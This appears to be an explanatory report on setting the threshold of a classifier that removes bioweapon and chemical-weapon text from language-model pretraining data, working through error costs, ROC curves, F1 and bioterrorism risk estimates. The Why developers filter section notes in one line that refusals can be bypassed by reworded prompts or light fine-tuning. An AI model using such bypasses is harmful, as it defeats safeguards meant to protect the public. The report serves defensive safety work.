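# Choosing the Threshold of a Hazard Filter for Pretraining Data

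## What the threshold of a hazard filter decides

A hazard filter removes documents on dangerous subjects, such as making biological or chemical weapons, from the text used to train a language model. A classifier, or a chain of classifiers, gives each document a score that is higher when the document looks more likely to be hazardous, and the filter removes every document that scores above a threshold set by the developer. Because classifiers make mistakes, a threshold low enough to catch nearly all the dangerous text also removes a good deal of harmless text. Raising it keeps more of both, so the developer has to choose how many errors of each kind to accept.

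### Why developers filter before pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, and often uses the most data and computing power. The model predicts each next word in a huge collection of documents, the corpus, most of it from the web. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so that later predictions are slightly better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then refines it in post-training, where it learns, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests.

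A corpus that covers nearly everything includes virology and toxic chemistry. Bengio and colleagues note that a model trained on virology papers may give better help with harmful work in biology. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of such weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

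Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove from a model that has already learned it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, point out that unlearning, the family of methods that try to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model, can struggle to remove all of it without damaging other abilities. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, stress that users can get around the refusals with a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training. Further training matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses.

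*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company filtered certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the two models' pretraining data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI reused the filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Developers mostly keep the settings of such filters private. Model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, often omit even the amount of data filtered, according to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

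According to the same review, a poorly set threshold is expensive to correct because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter did not work, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. The developer therefore has to choose the threshold early, on incomplete evidence.

### From a score to a removal

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) and described how it works in *Deep Ignorance*, which makes it a useful example. The filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the corpus without further review, and this step took almost no computation. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish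 hazardous biology from everything else. The classifier scored long documents in pieces, and the filter removed the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold.

The team ran this classifier at two thresholds on a collection of 89 million documents for the last phase of training. A threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of the documents, and a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%. The scores were the same in both cases, so the difference of about 2.6 million documents came only from the threshold.

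A score of 0.5 means an even chance that the document is hazardous only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the true probability. Classifiers do not produce calibrated scores by default. Thresholds also do not carry over from one classifier to another. Chen and colleagues reported results at a threshold of 0.939 on their own classifier, but that figure alone does not show whether their filter was stricter or laxer than one set at 0.0105 on another classifier. Comparing thresholds requires the error rates they produce.

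### Four outcomes and four rates

Every document in the corpus is either hazardous or benign, and the filter either removes it or keeps it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Filter removes it | Filter keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous document** | correct removal | miss (false negative) |
| **Benign document** | false removal (false positive) | correctly kept |

According to *DETER* (2026), a study of a related training method, a miss leaves the document available for the model to learn from, and a false removal takes away text that might have been useful. Some filters, such as Rathi and Radford's, work on single words or word fragments instead of whole documents, so an otherwise harmless page can lose one dangerous passage and keep the rest. The same four outcomes apply to these smaller units.

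Four rates summarise how a filter performs:

- **Recall** is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes. A recall of 95% means that 5% of the hazardous documents are misses.
- The **false-removal rate** is the share of benign documents that the filter removes.
- **Precision** is the share of removed documents that are hazardous.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all documents in the corpus that are hazardous. It describes the corpus, and the threshold has no effect on it.

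A threshold's operating point is its miss rate and false-removal rate. The residual leakage is the hazardous text that the filter misses and the model still trains on, measured as a count or a rate.

All of these figures depend on how "hazardous" is defined. Defining it is hard because, as Bengio and colleagues note, whether a text is harmful depends on context. A paper on how a virus spreads, for example, is useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers. A filter with 99% recall finds 99% of the text its makers labeled hazardous. The labels are taken as given in the rest of the argument.

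To illustrate the rates, suppose a corpus holds 100 million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous, a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The developer has one classifier and considers three thresholds, from the highest (A) to the lowest (C), which also appear in later sections.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Recall | False-removal rate | Misses | False removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
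| A | 80% | 0.1% | 2,000 | about 0.1 million | 7.4% |
| B | 95% | 1% | 500 | about 1.0 million | 0.94% |
| C | 99% | 8% | 100 | about 8.0 million | 0.12% |

### Why rare hazards make precision low

The precision in the last column is low because hazardous documents are rare in the corpus. At threshold A, more than nine removals in ten are mistakes, and at threshold C only about one in 800 is correct. Even so, a classifier that finds 80% of the hazardous documents while wrongly removing one benign document in a thousand is fairly good.

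For every hazardous document in the example there are 9,999 benign ones. Threshold A wrongly removes 0.1% of those, which makes about ten false removals for each hazardous document in the corpus. Against these ten stands 0.8 of a correct removal, since recall is 80%. Precision is therefore 0.8 divided by 10.8, or 7.4%. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-removal rate × (1 − prevalence))

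With threshold A unchanged, precision would be 99.9% if half of all documents were hazardous, 89% if 1 in 100 were, about 44% if 1 in 1,000 were, and the 7.4% shown in the table if 1 in 10,000 were. For half of its removals to be correct at that last prevalence, with the same recall, the filter could remove only about 8 in every 100,000 benign documents. When doctors screen healthy people for rare diseases, most positive results are false alarms for the same reason.

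A precision figure from a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a real corpus unless hazards are about equally common in both. O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on about 30,000 documents, of which more than a third were hazardous. The list found 98% of the hazardous ones, with a precision of 44%. The same list, used by itself, removed 8.42% of the main pretraining corpus, or about 34.5 million of its roughly 410 million documents. If 1 in 10,000 documents in that corpus were hazardous, there would be about 41,000 of them, and the list's precision could not exceed 0.12% even if it caught every one. Dual-use biology may well be more common than that, but at 1 in 1,000 the maximum precision would still be only 1.2%.

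A filter with low precision may still remove little data. Threshold B has a precision below 1%, but it discards only about 1% of the corpus. The developer's loss depends on how many benign documents the filter removes and how useful they were, and precision measures neither. Precision does affect whether people could check the removals by hand. At threshold B, they would have to read about a million documents to confirm 9,500 hazardous ones.

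### Why the classifier cannot choose

Each step down from A to C reduces misses and increases false removals. No threshold beats another on both counts, so the developer cannot rank them from the table alone. A better classifier would improve the figures in every row, but the developer would still have to choose a threshold.

Accuracy, the share of all documents that the filter treats correctly, is the most familiar measure of performance, but it is a poor guide to choosing the threshold here. It is higher for a filter that removes nothing (99.99%) than for threshold A (99.90%), because the only errors of a filter that removes nothing are the 10,000 hazardous documents it lets through.

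A more defensible candidate is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Rathi and Radford set their threshold by default where F1 was highest. That was sensible for their purpose, because they were comparing filtering methods and removing medicine, a harmless stand-in that was plentiful in their corpus. In the invented example, where the hazard is rare, F1 is 0.136 at threshold A, 0.019 at B and 0.002 at C. Choosing the highest F1 therefore means choosing A, which leaves 2,000 hazardous documents in the corpus. A scores highest by a wide margin because the hazard's rarity makes precision very low at the other thresholds. F1 doesn't account for the harm those documents could do, so a developer who follows it makes a judgement about the harm of each error without examining that harm.

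Moving from A to B prevents 1,500 misses and adds about 900,000 false removals, or 600 for every miss prevented. Moving from B to C prevents another 400 misses and adds about 7 million false removals, or roughly 17,500 for each. To choose between the thresholds, the developer has to judge whether keeping one hazardous document out of the corpus is worth losing 600 harmless ones, or 17,500. The scores are not enough to decide this, because they estimate how likely a document is to be hazardous, not how much harm a mistake would do. The developer therefore has to supply a cost ratio, the number of false removals that are as bad as one miss. The next section calculates a threshold from this ratio.

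O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much data so that fewer hazardous documents would get through the filter. Chen and colleagues treated the threshold as a trade-off between safety and usefulness, to be set according to the model's use, and highlighted a setting at which they found no significant loss of harmless abilities. Both approaches are defensible, but they reflect different priorities.

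The two errors also affect different people. If a miss does harm, it harms members of the public who had no say in the threshold and may never have used the model. False removals burden the developer, who gets a weaker product, and the users who wanted the missing knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly reduces the model's ability in chemistry and biology, so a biochemistry student would notice before a novelist would. The developer can measure this loss on standard tests before release, whereas the harm from a miss may appear late or never. A developer who counts only its own losses will therefore tend to set the threshold higher than the public would want. False removals also affect the public, though, because some of the users who lose out are doctors and vaccine researchers.

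## Calculating a threshold from the costs of the two errors

After choosing a cost ratio, a developer can find the threshold with a short calculation. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the calculation for machine learning, and doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to operate. The ratio alone determines the threshold if the scores are calibrated. Otherwise, the developer can still choose a good threshold by measuring error rates at several candidate thresholds.

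### The rule for a single document

Let p be the probability that a given document is hazardous, c_FN the cost of a miss, and c_FP the cost of a false removal. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing.

Keeping the document does harm only if it is hazardous, so the expected cost of keeping it is p × c_FN. Removing it wastes something only if it is benign, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − p) × c_FP. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when

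(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides turns this into c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the sum of the two costs leaves p by itself:

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

The absolute size of the costs drops out. If R is the cost ratio, c_FN ÷ c_FP, then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by c_FP gives

threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + R)

A cost ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5. A ratio of 9 gives 0.1, a ratio of 99 gives 0.01, and a ratio of 999 gives 0.001.

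Suppose that R is 99 and a document has a 2% chance of being hazardous. Keeping it has an expected loss equivalent to 0.02 × 99, or 1.98, benign documents, and removing it has an expected loss of 0.98. The developer should therefore remove it, even though it is 98% likely to be harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank applies the same reasoning when it refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

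The formula can also be used to find the cost ratio that an existing threshold implies. A threshold t on a calibrated score implies a ratio of (1 − t) ÷ t, whether or not the person who set it had a ratio in mind. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, interpret thresholds this way for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which imply cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. These ratios differ by a factor of more than ten for an operation the clinicians knew well, so people may also disagree widely about hazardous text.

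### What the rule takes for granted

For simplicity, the derivation sets the cost of correct decisions at zero. In Elkan's general version, c_FN is how much worse it is to keep a hazardous document than to remove it, and c_FP is how much worse it is to remove a benign document than to keep it. The difference matters when a hazardous paper also contains ordinary biology. If removing it loses as much useful knowledge as removing a typical benign document, the developer should subtract 1 from the cost ratio. This barely changes the threshold at a ratio of 1,000, but at a ratio of 2 it raises the threshold from one third to one half.

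Elkan also requires that each mistake cost more than the corresponding correct decision. A developer who thought that false removals cost nothing would have no reason to keep any of the corpus.

A more troublesome assumption is that all misses cost the same and all false removals cost the same. Elkan's credit card example violates it, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. The cost of missing a hazardous document varies at least as much. A tested laboratory protocol and a magazine article about the same pathogen may both be labeled "hazardous", but few people would give them the same cost. A filter with one threshold for all documents uses average costs. The rule also works with a separate ratio for each document or type of document, if the developer can estimate those ratios, because the derivation treats each document by itself.

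The costs must also be additive, so that the five-hundredth miss does as much harm as the first. This is doubtful for text that repeats what other documents already contain. The next section considers cost ratios that change with the number of misses.

Lastly, p has to be a real probability. Van Calster and colleagues show why this matters with 894 patients on whom the ADNEX model had not been trained. These patients had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, so its scores were too low. When a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but the lowest total cost on these patients came at 6%.

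The published thresholds of hazard filters would imply strange cost ratios if the filters' scores were treated as probabilities. Chen and colleagues highlighted a threshold of 0.939, which would imply a cost ratio of 0.065, as though losing one benign document were about 15 times as bad as leaving in a hazardous one. A team working on weapons risks probably did not hold that view. It is more likely that their scores were not calibrated, and in any case they chose the threshold by looking at how the trained models performed. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, which would imply a ratio of about 94. That sounds more reasonable but is no more reliable. They report that they kept tuning to a minimum to avoid overfitting.

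Large cost ratios make calibration even harder. At a ratio of 1,000, the filter has to separate documents with a 1 in 500 chance of being hazardous from those with a 1 in 2,000 chance. Developers can correct scores that are too high or too low, as a later section explains, or they can avoid relying on the scores as probabilities.

### Comparing thresholds by what each further catch costs

To calculate the threshold, a developer needs the number of misses and false removals at each candidate threshold. The developer starts from a high threshold and lowers it as long as each additional hazardous document caught adds fewer than R false removals. The ratio of false removals added to misses prevented is called the marginal exchange rate.

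If the scores are calibrated, this procedure gives the same threshold as the formula. Consider 1,000 documents that all score just above 0.01. About 10 are hazardous and 990 are benign, so removing them all means 99 false removals for each hazardous document caught. A developer with a cost ratio of 99 is indifferent between removing and keeping them, and the formula also gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 0.01. Hazardous documents are rarer at lower scores, so each catch there requires more false removals.

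The exchange rate is more practical than the formula because it works with any scores that put documents in a useful order. If an engineer divided every score by 100, the formula would give the wrong threshold, but the counts of misses and false removals at each position in the ranking would stay the same.

Here is the calculation for the invented thresholds A, B and C. The two extremes, removing nothing and removing everything, are options as well.

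| Step | Further hazardous documents caught | Further false removals | False removals per further catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing → A | 8,000 | about 0.1 million | 12.5 |
| A → B | 1,500 | about 0.9 million | 600 |
| B → C | 400 | about 7.0 million | 17,500 |
| C → remove everything | 100 | about 92 million | 920,000 |

If a developer's cost ratio is below 12.5, not filtering is better than using any of these thresholds. Threshold A is best for ratios from 12.5 to 600, B for ratios from 600 to about 17,500, and C for ratios from there to about 920,000. Above that, discarding the whole corpus would be better, so the ratio must have an upper limit for anyone who still wants to train a model.

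Because these ranges are wide, a developer can often choose a threshold without knowing the precise ratio. For example, B is the right choice if a miss is as bad as anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000 false removals. The exact ratio matters only near a boundary between ranges. With more thresholds to choose from, the ranges would be narrower, but a small error in the ratio would then lead only to a neighbouring threshold with nearly the same total cost.

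Using the average rate in place of the marginal rate can lead a developer to choose the wrong threshold. Threshold C catches 9,900 hazardous documents and wrongly removes about 8 million benign ones, or about 808 per catch. For a developer with a cost ratio of 1,000, C is better than no filter, since it lowers the total cost, counted in benign documents, from 10 million to 8.1 million. But B has a total cost of only 1.5 million. Moving from B to C catches 400 more hazardous documents and wrongly removes about 17,500 more benign ones for each. This high rate doesn't show in C's average, which includes thousands of catches that required far fewer wrongful removals.

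Another mistake is to look only one step ahead. Imagine a fourth threshold between A and B with a recall of 85% and a false-removal rate of 0.8%. Moving to it from A costs 1,400 false removals per further catch, which is too much at a cost ratio of 1,000, so a developer who tested one step at a time would stop at A. Going on to B would then cost only 200 per catch, and the whole move from A to B costs 600, which is worth paying. With calibrated scores this cannot happen, since the price of a catch rises steadily as the threshold falls. On measured data it can, either because the scores rank documents badly in some range or because the test set is small. The remedy is to add up the total cost at every threshold and take the lowest:

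total cost = R × misses + false removals

### The slope of the ROC curve

Test reports on classifiers often give rates instead of counts, as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a hazard filter, the curve shows recall on the vertical axis and the false-removal rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. It runs from the lower left, where the filter removes nothing, to the upper right, where the filter removes everything. The slope between two points is the gain in recall divided by the rise in the false-removal rate.

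Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to find the cheapest point on such a curve. If π is the prevalence, the expected cost per document is

π × (1 − recall) × c_FN + (1 − π) × false-removal rate × c_FP

Points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line. Setting the cost of two points equal and rearranging gives the slope of that line:

slope = (1 − π) ÷ (π × R)

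Lines nearer the upper left corner have lower costs, so the best threshold is at the point where the curve touches the highest line of this slope. To find it, the developer lowers the threshold while the curve is steeper than (1 − π) ÷ (π × R) and stops when it becomes flatter. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which benign cases outnumber the others by five to one. If both errors cost the same, the critical slope is 5, so only the steep beginning of the curve is worth using. If a miss is 25 times as costly, the critical slope is one fifth, and the best point is much further to the right.

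In the invented corpus, (1 − π) ÷ π is 9,999, so the critical slope at a cost ratio of 1,000 is about 10. The curve's slope is 16.7 between A and B, which is above the critical slope, and 0.57 between B and C, which is below it, so the developer should choose B. This is the same condition as before, expressed in rates.

Under the slope formula, the critical slope rises as hazardous documents become rarer. With the same two classifier rates and cost ratio of 1,000, the critical slope drops to about 0.1 if 1 document in 100 is hazardous, and C becomes the best threshold. If only 1 in a million is hazardous, the critical slope is about 1,000. Even the first part of the curve, with a slope of 800, is then too flat, and the developer should remove nothing, because each further percentage point of benign text that the filter discards would prevent very few misses.

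Prevalence does not appear in 1 ÷ (1 + R) because a calibrated score already reflects it. If hazards became a hundred times rarer, a calibrated classifier would give nearly every document a lower score, and fewer documents would exceed the same threshold. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting probabilities when the prevalence changes but the documents within each class stay the same. The adjustment matters for hazard filters because developers usually train them on samples much richer in hazards than the corpus. About a third of the documents O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier were examples of the text to remove.

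Provost and Fawcett's method is for people who don't know the exact costs or prevalence. It first rules out thresholds that can't be best at any cost ratio or prevalence. If you stretch a string over the top of all the points on the graph, from the lower left corner to the upper right, these thresholds are the points below the string. A, B and C all lie on the string, and the imaginary fourth threshold lies below it. The method can compare several classifiers on one graph, so a developer can discard some filters without agreeing on a cost ratio.

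### Why the area under the curve does not settle the choice

Researchers often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous document scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Joining the invented classifier's points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.992.

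The AUC cannot help a developer choose between A, B and C, because all three points lie on the same curve and the AUC is the area under that whole curve. It can be used to compare classifiers, but it is not reliable for that here either. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) explains that using the AUC is equivalent to combining results over a range of possible thresholds. In this example, 92% of the graph's width lies to the right of C, where the filter would discard more than 8% of all benign text. Most of the area therefore comes from thresholds that hardly any developer would consider.

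Suppose a second classifier has a recall of 50%, 90% and 100% at the same three false-removal rates of 0.1%, 1% and 8%. The area under its curve is about 0.993, slightly larger than the first classifier's. But it misses 1,000 hazardous documents instead of 500 at a false-removal rate of 1%, and 5,000 instead of 2,000 at 0.1%. It is clearly the worse filter for a developer with a cost ratio of 1,000. It becomes the better one only above a ratio of about 14,000, when catching every hazardous document is worth losing 8% of the harmless ones.

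Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, note that ranking classifiers by such averages may not match their performance at the threshold eventually used. They consider the averages useful when someone must choose a classifier before the threshold is known. Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC more firmly. They argue that it is not misleading when the condition is rare, because it is meant to measure how well the scores separate two groups, not to reflect the costs of errors. On either view, the threshold has to be chosen by other means.

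### What maximising F1 assumes

F1 does pick out a threshold, because it changes along the curve, and a short calculation gives the cost ratio behind that choice.

F1 can be written as twice the number of correct removals, divided by the number of documents removed plus the number of hazardous documents in the corpus:

F1 = 2 × correct removals ÷ (documents removed + hazardous documents)

Suppose the filter removes one more document, which has a probability p of being hazardous. On average, the numerator of F1 grows by 2p and the denominator grows by 1. F1 rises if 2p is greater than its current value, F, and falls if 2p is smaller, so removing more documents raises F1 until p falls to F ÷ 2. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

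Putting F ÷ 2 into the formula for the implied cost ratio gives

R = 2 ÷ F − 1

*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) reaches the same ratio without needing calibrated scores. It shows that maximising F1 is equivalent to minimising total cost when a miss costs 1 − F/2 and a false positive costs F/2, where F is again the best achievable F1.

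Rathi and Radford's final classifier for single tokens (words or fragments of words) reached an F1 of 0.894 on test text. If its scores are calibrated, that F1 implies a threshold of about 0.45 and a cost ratio of 1.24, meaning that leaving in a token that should have been removed is 1.24 times as bad as deleting one that should have stayed. For their classifier of whole documents, which had an F1 of 0.941, the ratio is 1.13.

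R depends on F, which depends on how good the classifier is. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1 and implies a cost ratio of 1. As the classifier gets worse, F1 falls and the implied ratio rises, so a developer who improves the filter and keeps maximising F1 is in effect treating hazardous text as less dangerous than before. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier gives every document the same score, labelling them all positive maximises expected F1, which for a hazard filter would mean deleting the corpus.

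When the threshold is chosen to maximise F1, the decision about a document also depends on the rest of the corpus. Lipton and colleagues describe an item with a 10% chance of being positive. If that is the highest probability in its batch, maximising F1 means labelling the item positive. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the threshold rises to about one third, so the same item is labelled negative. With fixed error costs, the decision about a document depends only on its own probability.

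Other measures also imply cost ratios. The Youden index is recall minus the false-removal rate, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising it is equivalent to setting the threshold at the prevalence. Three common measures lead to three different thresholds on the invented corpus.

| Measure to maximise | Implied cost ratio | Value in the invented corpus | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
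| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | Remove nothing |
| F1 | 2 ÷ F − 1 | about 14 | A |
| Youden index | (1 − π) ÷ π | 9,999 | B |

None of these ratios comes from a judgement about weapons. The ratio for the Youden index is the number of benign documents per hazardous one, so adding a million recipes to the corpus would raise it. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures, and only F1 failed both of their tests. A model with the correct probabilities may not get the best F1, and F1 mixes a statistical description with a judgement of usefulness without properly accounting for the costs of errors.

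A developer could give recall more weight than precision by using F2, a variant of F1. The results of Puthiya Parambath and colleagues imply a cost ratio of 5 ÷ F − 1 for F2. At an F2 of 0.9, the ratio is about 4.6, which is higher than for F1 but still depends on the quality of the classifier.

The teams that have published hazard filters give little sign of believing that a miss is only 1.2 times as bad as a false removal when the text concerns weapons. Rathi and Radford were removing medical text, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered too much on purpose. Chen and colleagues did use F1, but to compare classifiers, and it was a poor guide even for that. The classifier with the highest F1, 0.96, made the filter worse when they added it as a second step, possibly because they had measured F1 on synthetic documents that differed from real ones. Even the clinicians least inclined to operate,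 with a ratio of 1.5, gave misses more weight than maximising F1 does at 0.894. Anyone who held a ratio of 1.2 would have to remove nothing from the invented corpus, because each hazardous document caught there came with at least 12.5 false removals.

A low cost ratio may still be justified for some kinds of text. One token rarely teaches a model anything dangerous by itself, and a document may only repeat what many others contain, so a single miss may do very little harm. This argument supports the same ratio whether the classifier's F1 is 0.6 or 0.9, and a developer who accepts it can put that ratio directly into the formula.

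## What a missed hazardous document costs

A missed document does no harm by sitting in a corpus. The model has to learn something from it, that knowledge has to help someone who wants to hurt people, and that person has to succeed. The expected cost of one miss is therefore roughly a product of four numbers:

cost of a miss = gain in the model's ability × rise in an attacker's chance of success per unit of ability × number of attackers × harm of a successful attack

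Experiments can measure the model's gain in ability and, with more difficulty, how much that gain helps an attacker. Estimates of the number of attackers and the size of the harm depend mostly on expert judgement.

### How much a model helps an attacker

Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what the user could get without it. Researchers measure it by giving one group a model and another group only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind from the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are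 too few to show much, so the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

Uplift looks much larger in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes manual skill that no text can teach. Another is that the models in the laboratory trial often gave wrong advice, as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) found from the trial's transcripts. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the figure of 1.4 is probably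 too low for current ones.

The right comparison also depends on what an attacker could use instead. Before releasing its model Beam, the developer Reflection tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than another model, Kimi K3, did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and without laboratory work, and its result as not statistically significant. Comparing Beam with another model still makes sense, because a missed document does less harm if an attacker can get the same knowledge from a model that is already available. But none of these trials measured the effect of filtering, because none compared a model trained on hazardous documents with one trained without them.

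### From uplift to expected harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that researchers use expert judgement to link a model's abilities to real harm because the path between them is too complex to calculate directly. The nuclear power industry also uses expert judgement to fill similar gaps. The most detailed public estimate for biology is Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which covers individuals or very small groups trying to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six quantities and rates the evidence for each.

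| Quantity | Evidence, in Righetti's rating |
|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | High |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Low |
| Share who could also overcome practical obstacles and avoid being stopped | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | Low |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Low |
| Deaths if it does | High, from natural pandemics |

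A "high" rating is imprecise. Righetti estimates 2.5 million deaths in an epidemic, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million.

He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused this way would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the difference at roughly $100 billion. The 90% range for deaths with AI's help runs from about 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and reached similar but somewhat lower middle estimates.

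If the 10,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus were equally responsible for the whole increase, each would account for 1.2 expected deaths, or about $10 million, a year. If losing a benign document cost $1,000, the cost ratio would be 10,000 and threshold B would be best. If it cost $10, the ratio would be a million and the developer should discard the whole corpus. The $10 million is probably too high for one model, since much of a model's ability in biology comes from harmless text and attackers have other sources. But Righetti leaves out states and larger groups, which pushes the estimate down. His range for deaths alone means the figure could be more than ten times too high or too low.

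Other surveys give figures of the same order. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts for the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

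Parry and colleagues could also check such judgements, because they had asked the same people to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median prediction for the group with models was 27%, about five times the true figure. Virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 40%. Nobody can run a trial to measure how many people would attempt an attack, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) names the lack of checks against reality as a central unsolved problem.

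Cases of misuse that companies detect help a little. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases of scientists whom Anthropic blocked from Claude. These cases show that some worrying users exist and that not all of them are novices. They don't give a rate, because they include only what one company noticed and published, and nobody keeps such records for models that people run on their own computers.

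Risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to uplift. When Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which models made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. One reason is that their definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which are unrelated to novices using a chatbot. A developer who multiplied the whole risk of an outbreak by the measured uplift would therefore overstate the harm from a missed document.

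### Three ways damage can grow

The harm from missing a hazardous document may depend on which others the filter misses, although this report has so far treated every miss as equally harmful. The documents may repeat one another, or each may contain one piece of a procedure that is useless without the other pieces. These two cases produce different damage curves, which show how total harm grows with the number of misses.

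Let the full damage be the harm done if all 10,000 hazardous documents stay in the corpus, measured in benign documents as before. With m misses, three possible curves are:

- **Linear:** damage is m ÷ 10,000 of the full amount. Every miss costs the same.
- **Saturating:** damage is 1 − exp(−m/100) of the full amount. The first misses do most of the harm.
- **Critical number:** damage is zero below some number of misses, here 1,000, and complete from there on.

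The saturating curve has a simple interpretation. Suppose each missed document independently has a 1% chance of teaching the model what an attacker needs. The chance that none of m missed documents teaches it is 0.99^m, or about exp(−m/100), so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − exp(−m/100).

The next table gives each option's total loss in millions of benign documents, assuming the full damage is as bad as losing 50 million of them. The percentages show how much of the full damage remains.

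| Option | Misses | Linear | Saturating | Critical number of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 10,000 | 50.0 (100%) | 50.0 (100%) | 50.0 (100%) |
| A | 2,000 | 10.1 (20%) | 50.1 (100%) | 50.1 (100%) |
| B | 500 | **3.5** (5%) | 50.7 (99.3%) | **1.0** (0%) |
| C | 100 | 8.5 (1%) | **39.6** (63.2%) | 8.0 (0%) |
| Remove everything | 0 | 100 (0%) | 100 (0%) | 100 (0%) |

On the linear curve, a full damage of 50 million gives a cost ratio of 5,000, and B is best, as in the earlier calculation. On the saturating curve, B is worse than no filter. It discards a million benign documents and leaves 99.3% of the damage, because the model learns nearly as much from 500 missed documents as from 10,000.

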